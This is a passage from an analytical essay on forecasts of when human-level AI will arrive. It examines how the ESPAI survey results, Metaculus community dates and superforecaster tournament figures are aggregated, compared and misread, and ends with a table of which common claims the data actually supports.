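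The size of a shift in years also depends on how steep the curve is. The 2022 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. The 2023 forecast reached 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Linear interpolation between those points gives 56% for 2060, though the true value is probably somewhat higher because combined curves tend to flatten. The same change can therefore be reported as 13 years sooner or as a rise of about six percentage points or slightly more. The 10% date moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

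### What changed besides opinion

ESPAI draws a new sample each round, and the last three rounds each invited authors who had published in the previous year. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four venues added in 2023 held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the new venues probably explain little of the 13-year fall.

Where respondents studied could matter more. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, people with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with one from North America. Suppose the Asian-educated group gives HLMI an average chance of 60% by 2047 and the North American-educated group gives it 40%. If the Asian-educated group's share of the sample rose from half to three-quarters, the combined probability would rise from 50% to 55%. At the slope of the 2023 curve, that would bring the 50% date forward by two or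 three years, even if no one's forecast changed.

The 2024 round may be biased in the other direction. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran it think it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. If those people expect HLMI sooner than other researchers do, the series understates the change.

The raw answers offer a check on the analysis. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, gives the median number of years that respondents named for FAOL. Adamczewski gives the same figures for the fixed-probabilities half in 2023:

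| Probability of FAOL | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 years (2066) | 40 years (2063) |
| 50% | 100 years (2116) | 70 years (2093) |
| 90% | 200 years (2216) | 100 years (2123) |

The 50% date in these answers moved 23 years earlier, and the published combined date moved 20 years earlier, from 2136 to 2116. Curve fitting and averaging therefore did not create the shift, although they did make the published date for 2016 two decades later than the median answer.

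Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for machines doing every task moved earlier, but their dates for most of the individual tasks compared moved later. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the two rounds and found later dates for 15 of them, as well as for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson. A task's date moves later whenever respondents in a new round give the same number of years as respondents in the old one. Between 2022 and 2023, dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and for all four occupations in the survey.

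Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to find significant shifts between the 2022 and 2023 fixed-probabilities answers. The test discards a set share of the highest and lowest answers in each group and compares the means of the rest. This suits answers given in years, because one very large answer can dominate the mean. The mean of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 100,000,000 years is about 20 million, but without the top and bottom answers it is about 22. The low p-values mean that differences this large would rarely occur if the two rounds had sampled people with the same beliefs. A significant result can still come from a change in the kind of people who answer. The results for 2022 and 2023 also don't support the one-year move between 2016 and 2022.

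### What a Metaculus date contains

The dates on Metaculus are much earlier. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed 23 August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general AI system (about 1,900). The second question has stricter criteria, including a robot that can assemble a model car.

Both dates are medians of the Community Prediction, which gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus FAQ generally describes the Community Prediction as a median, but a passage on groups of questions mentions "a median or a weighted aggregate". On a date question, each user submits a whole curve, and taking the median of the curves gives different tails from averaging them. Under either method, the date depends on who is forecasting and how recently they did so.

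Suppose five people have 50% dates of 2029, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2050. With equal weights, the median is 2032. If two newcomers join with dates of 2028 and 2029, it falls to 2030. It also falls to 2030 if nobody joins but the two people with the latest dates stop updating, and their old forecasts come to count a third as much as the others. Nobody has changed a forecast in either case. A chart of the community date over time therefore combines revised forecasts with changes in participation, which are hard to see from outside.

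Every date question has a range with an upper bound. If that bound is open, forecasters can put probability beyond it, and the question can resolve there too. Metaculus's question about when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly resolved as "later than 29 March 2022", the last date in its range. A crowd that puts 30% of its probability beyond the bound can still have a median inside the range, but the forecast does not show how much of that 30% is on "a few years later" and how much is on "never".

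If the bound is closed, forecasters must put all their probability inside the range. The forecaster with the counters gives "never" 20% and has a 50% date of 2050. If a question had a closed bound at the end of 2080, she could stretch her curve to reach 100% by then. Her 50% date would become 2045, when her real curve is at 40%, and her answer would be a conditional forecast even though nobody had asked for one.

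The gap of about four years between the two Metaculus dates is not a forecast of how long general AI will take to follow the weakly general kind. Consider someone who sees three equally likely futures:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| Second future | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Third future | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| Median | 2028 | 2032 | 1 year |

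The forecaster's two medians are four years apart, yet she gives a two-thirds chance to a gap of one year. Metaculus would have to ask its community about the gap directly to learn what they think it will be.

Comparing Metaculus's 2032 with ESPAI's 2042 is harder still. ESPAI asked about HLMI, which is a higher bar than the list of tests in the Metaculus question. Its answers are also 19 months older than the Metaculus reading. AI Impacts invited its respondents because they had published research, while Metaculus users chose to take part, and the two organisations combine answers differently. Any of these differences could explain the ten-year gap. Measuring how much is due to the definitions would require the same people to answer both questions at the same time.

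### Two answers from one tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject specialists made long-range forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050 on one question, and their median date for AGI on another was 2060.

If the two figures were points on a single curve, the probability would rise from 20.5% to 50% within ten years. The annual hazard would then be about 4.6% in the 2050s, against 0.8% from 2022 to 2050. One person could believe this, for example if she expected a particular technology to mature around 2050, but it would be an odd view for a whole group.

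A simpler explanation is that the questions were about different events. The first was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and the second was about when an advanced AI system would arrive. Someone can expect such a system to arrive years before Bostrom calls it AGI.

Even if the events had been identical, the figures would allow only one strict check. Suppose that 20.5% is the median probability for 2050 and 2060 is the median date for a 50% chance, both from the same group with an odd number of respondents. Because 20.5% is below one half, the result about medians proved earlier requires the median date to fall after 2050. The date 2060 meets this requirement, but so would 2051 or 2150.

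In 2026, superforecasters on LEAP, the institute's later panel, gave a median date of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Subtracting that date from the tournament's unconditional date of 2060 would ignore both this condition and the difference between the two definitions of AGI.

The 2023 ESPAI allows a similar comparison within one survey. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. An estimate of a third of the distance in 10 years, for example, implies another 20 years at a steady pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL.

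The projection's rough match with 24 years could be a coincidence, so it does not show that HLMI's date is right. The projection ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents reported faster progress in the second half of their time in the area, and this makes the projected date too late. It also covers one area at a time, which makes the date too early, because HLMI cannot arrive until the slowest area is ready.

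### Three kinds of spread

A range of dates or a shaded band on a chart can represent one person's uncertainty, disagreement between people, or sampling error, which is the amount by which a result would vary if the survey had happened to reach other researchers. For HLMI in 2023, they look like this:

| Kind of spread | Figure from the 2023 survey |
|---|---|
| One person's uncertainty | 10% chance within 5 years and 90% within 50 (median answers) |
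| Disagreement between people | 50% date 7 years away for an early respondent and 50 years away for a late one (15th and 85th percentiles) |
| Sampling error in the combined curve | At most about 2.4 percentage points either way |

The first two rows use the fixed-probabilities answers. The third is about the 95% confidence band that Grace and colleagues draw around their average curve. Adamczewski explains that this is a bootstrap interval. To make one, a computer draws a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average curve. It does this many times and keeps the middle 95% of the results for each year.

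A probability has to lie between 0% and 100%, so the standard deviation across people cannot exceed 50 points. With 1,714 independent answers, the usual formula for a 95% margin then gives the limit of 2.4 points (1.96 × 50/√1,714). The margin reaches this limit when half of the respondents are certain that HLMI will arrive by some year and the other half are certain that it will not, so the band can be narrow even when respondents are completely polarised.

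The band also narrows when more people answer. The 2023 round had 3.8 times as many respondents as the 2022 round, which would roughly halve the band's width even if people disagreed just as much. Grace and colleagues warn in a caption that the narrower band reflects the larger sample, not convergence in respondents' predictions.

Sampling error still helps judge whether a change between rounds could be chance. The 2024 forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, while linear interpolation of the 2023 forecast gives about 41%. If only 800 of the 1,580 respondents in 2024 answered about HLMI, the margin of error on the difference would be at most about four points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the five-year shift, provided that the two rounds surveyed comparable researchers and combined their answers in the same way.

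Disagreement among respondents is much larger than sampling error. In Adamczewski's merged forecast for HLMI and FAOL, the middle half of individual curves runs from 1% to 60% for 2048. This range also reflects whether respondents were asked about tasks or occupations, and whether they were asked for years or probabilities. The fixed-years question about automating retail sales avoids these effects because everyone read the same words. The middle half of its answers for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% from 10% to 98%.

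Adamczewski shades only the middle half of the curves on his charts because a band holding 95% of them would cover almost the whole plot. Neither edge of such a band is one person's forecast, because someone whose curve is near the bottom in 2048 may be near the top by 2103.

### One date, two dates or a range

Adamczewski recommends against reducing the survey to its 50% date. In a very short summary, he would say that experts find full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. A longer version adds the range covering the middle half of expert opinion for each year. He notes that rounding the years to 2050 and 2100 loses nothing of value.

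Reporting both a 20% date and an 80% date is better than reporting a single date. Readers are unlikely to take either one for the predicted year, and the 55 years between them show the uncertainty. However, the 80% date is often the least reliable part of the curve. The fixed-years questions about HLMI stop at 40 years, but the 80% date under probability averaging, 2110, is 87 years after the survey.

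His shortest version, that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103", is harder to defend. The merged curve puts 60% of its probability in that range. By linear interpolation, it also puts 60% before about 2083. Saying that full automation is most likely to become feasible before 2083 would therefore be equally well supported, but it would lead readers to expect it sooner.

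The longer version uses the phrase "the median expert thinks". Adamczewski concedes that this is a simplification, since the survey asked nobody about 2048 or 2103. It also suggests that one expert holds both views, which need not be so:

| | By 2048 | By 2103 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 20% | 95% |
| Expert Y | 5% | 80% |
| Expert Z | 60% | 70% |
| Median | 20% | 80% |

Expert X gives the median forecast for 2048 and expert Y gives the median for 2103, but neither gives both. The wording "Half of the fitted forecasts give it a 20% chance or less by 2048" is a little longer but accurate.

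The phrase fits the published HLMI date of 2047 even less well, because Grace and colleagues got that date by averaging probabilities. On a median-pooled curve, half of the individual forecasts reach 50% by the combined 50% date. Adamczewski found that averaging and taking the median give similar 50% dates for HLMI, so about half of the 2023 curves probably reach 50% by the late 2040s. This would not hold for every survey that averages probabilities.

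His main evidence that readers get a selective picture is his count of citing papers, in which six of seven gave only the HLMI date. The sample is small because he looked at only the first two pages of Google Scholar results, and 11 of the 20 works there gave no survey figures. Still, if a coin toss had decided which milestone each of those six papers gave, all six would have given HLMI only one time in 64. The preference is probably real, but the count does not explain it. The abstract gives HLMI first, and many citing authors may have read only the abstract.

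A summary could print both milestones and also give probabilities for fixed years. It can report the average fixed-years answers without fitting a curve. In 2023, for example, the average answer was a 35% chance of HLMI within 20 years. If every round asked about the same calendar years, such as 2040 and 2050, readers could also compare rounds directly. A careful report would still name the format, because fixed-years questions give later dates than the other format.

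### Common statements and what they need

In this table, statements marked "read directly" repeat a reported answer or a published figure. "Bounded" means that the published figures give only a range. Each remaining statement holds only under the assumption named beside it.

| Statement | Status | Reason or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| "Asked for years in 2023, the median researcher named 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI" | Read directly | It is a raw answer |
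| "The published 50% date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier from 2016 to 2024" | Read directly | 2061 and 2042 are both published |
| "AI researchers changed their minds by 19 years" | Depends on an assumption | Comparable samples and methods, and no belief in arrival before 2024 |
| "Researchers give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047" | Depends on an assumption | Fitted curves, averaged probabilities and an even split between question formats |
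| "The 2023 forecast gives HLMI a better than even chance by 2060" | Bounded | Between 50% and 80% |
| "LEAP's median expert gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050" | Bounded | Anywhere from almost zero to 50%, if 2050 is the middle of the experts' own conditional medians |
| "Metaculus's median for weakly general AI was August 2028 in July 2026" | Read directly | It is the displayed community date |
| "Metaculus forecasters became more optimistic because the date moved earlier" | Depends on an assumption | The same people, with the same weights, at both times |
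| "General AI will follow weakly general AI by about four years" | Depends on an assumption | The same gap in every future |
| "Superforecasters in 2022 saw AGI's chances rise from 20.5% to 50% during the 2050s" | Depends on an assumption | Both tournament questions described one event |
| "Researchers agreed more in 2023, because the confidence band was narrower" | Depends on an assumption | Equal sample sizes, which the two rounds did not have |
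| "Full automation is most likely between 2048 and 2103" | Depends on an assumption | HLMI and FAOL are one milestone with equal weight, and the median is the right combining rule |
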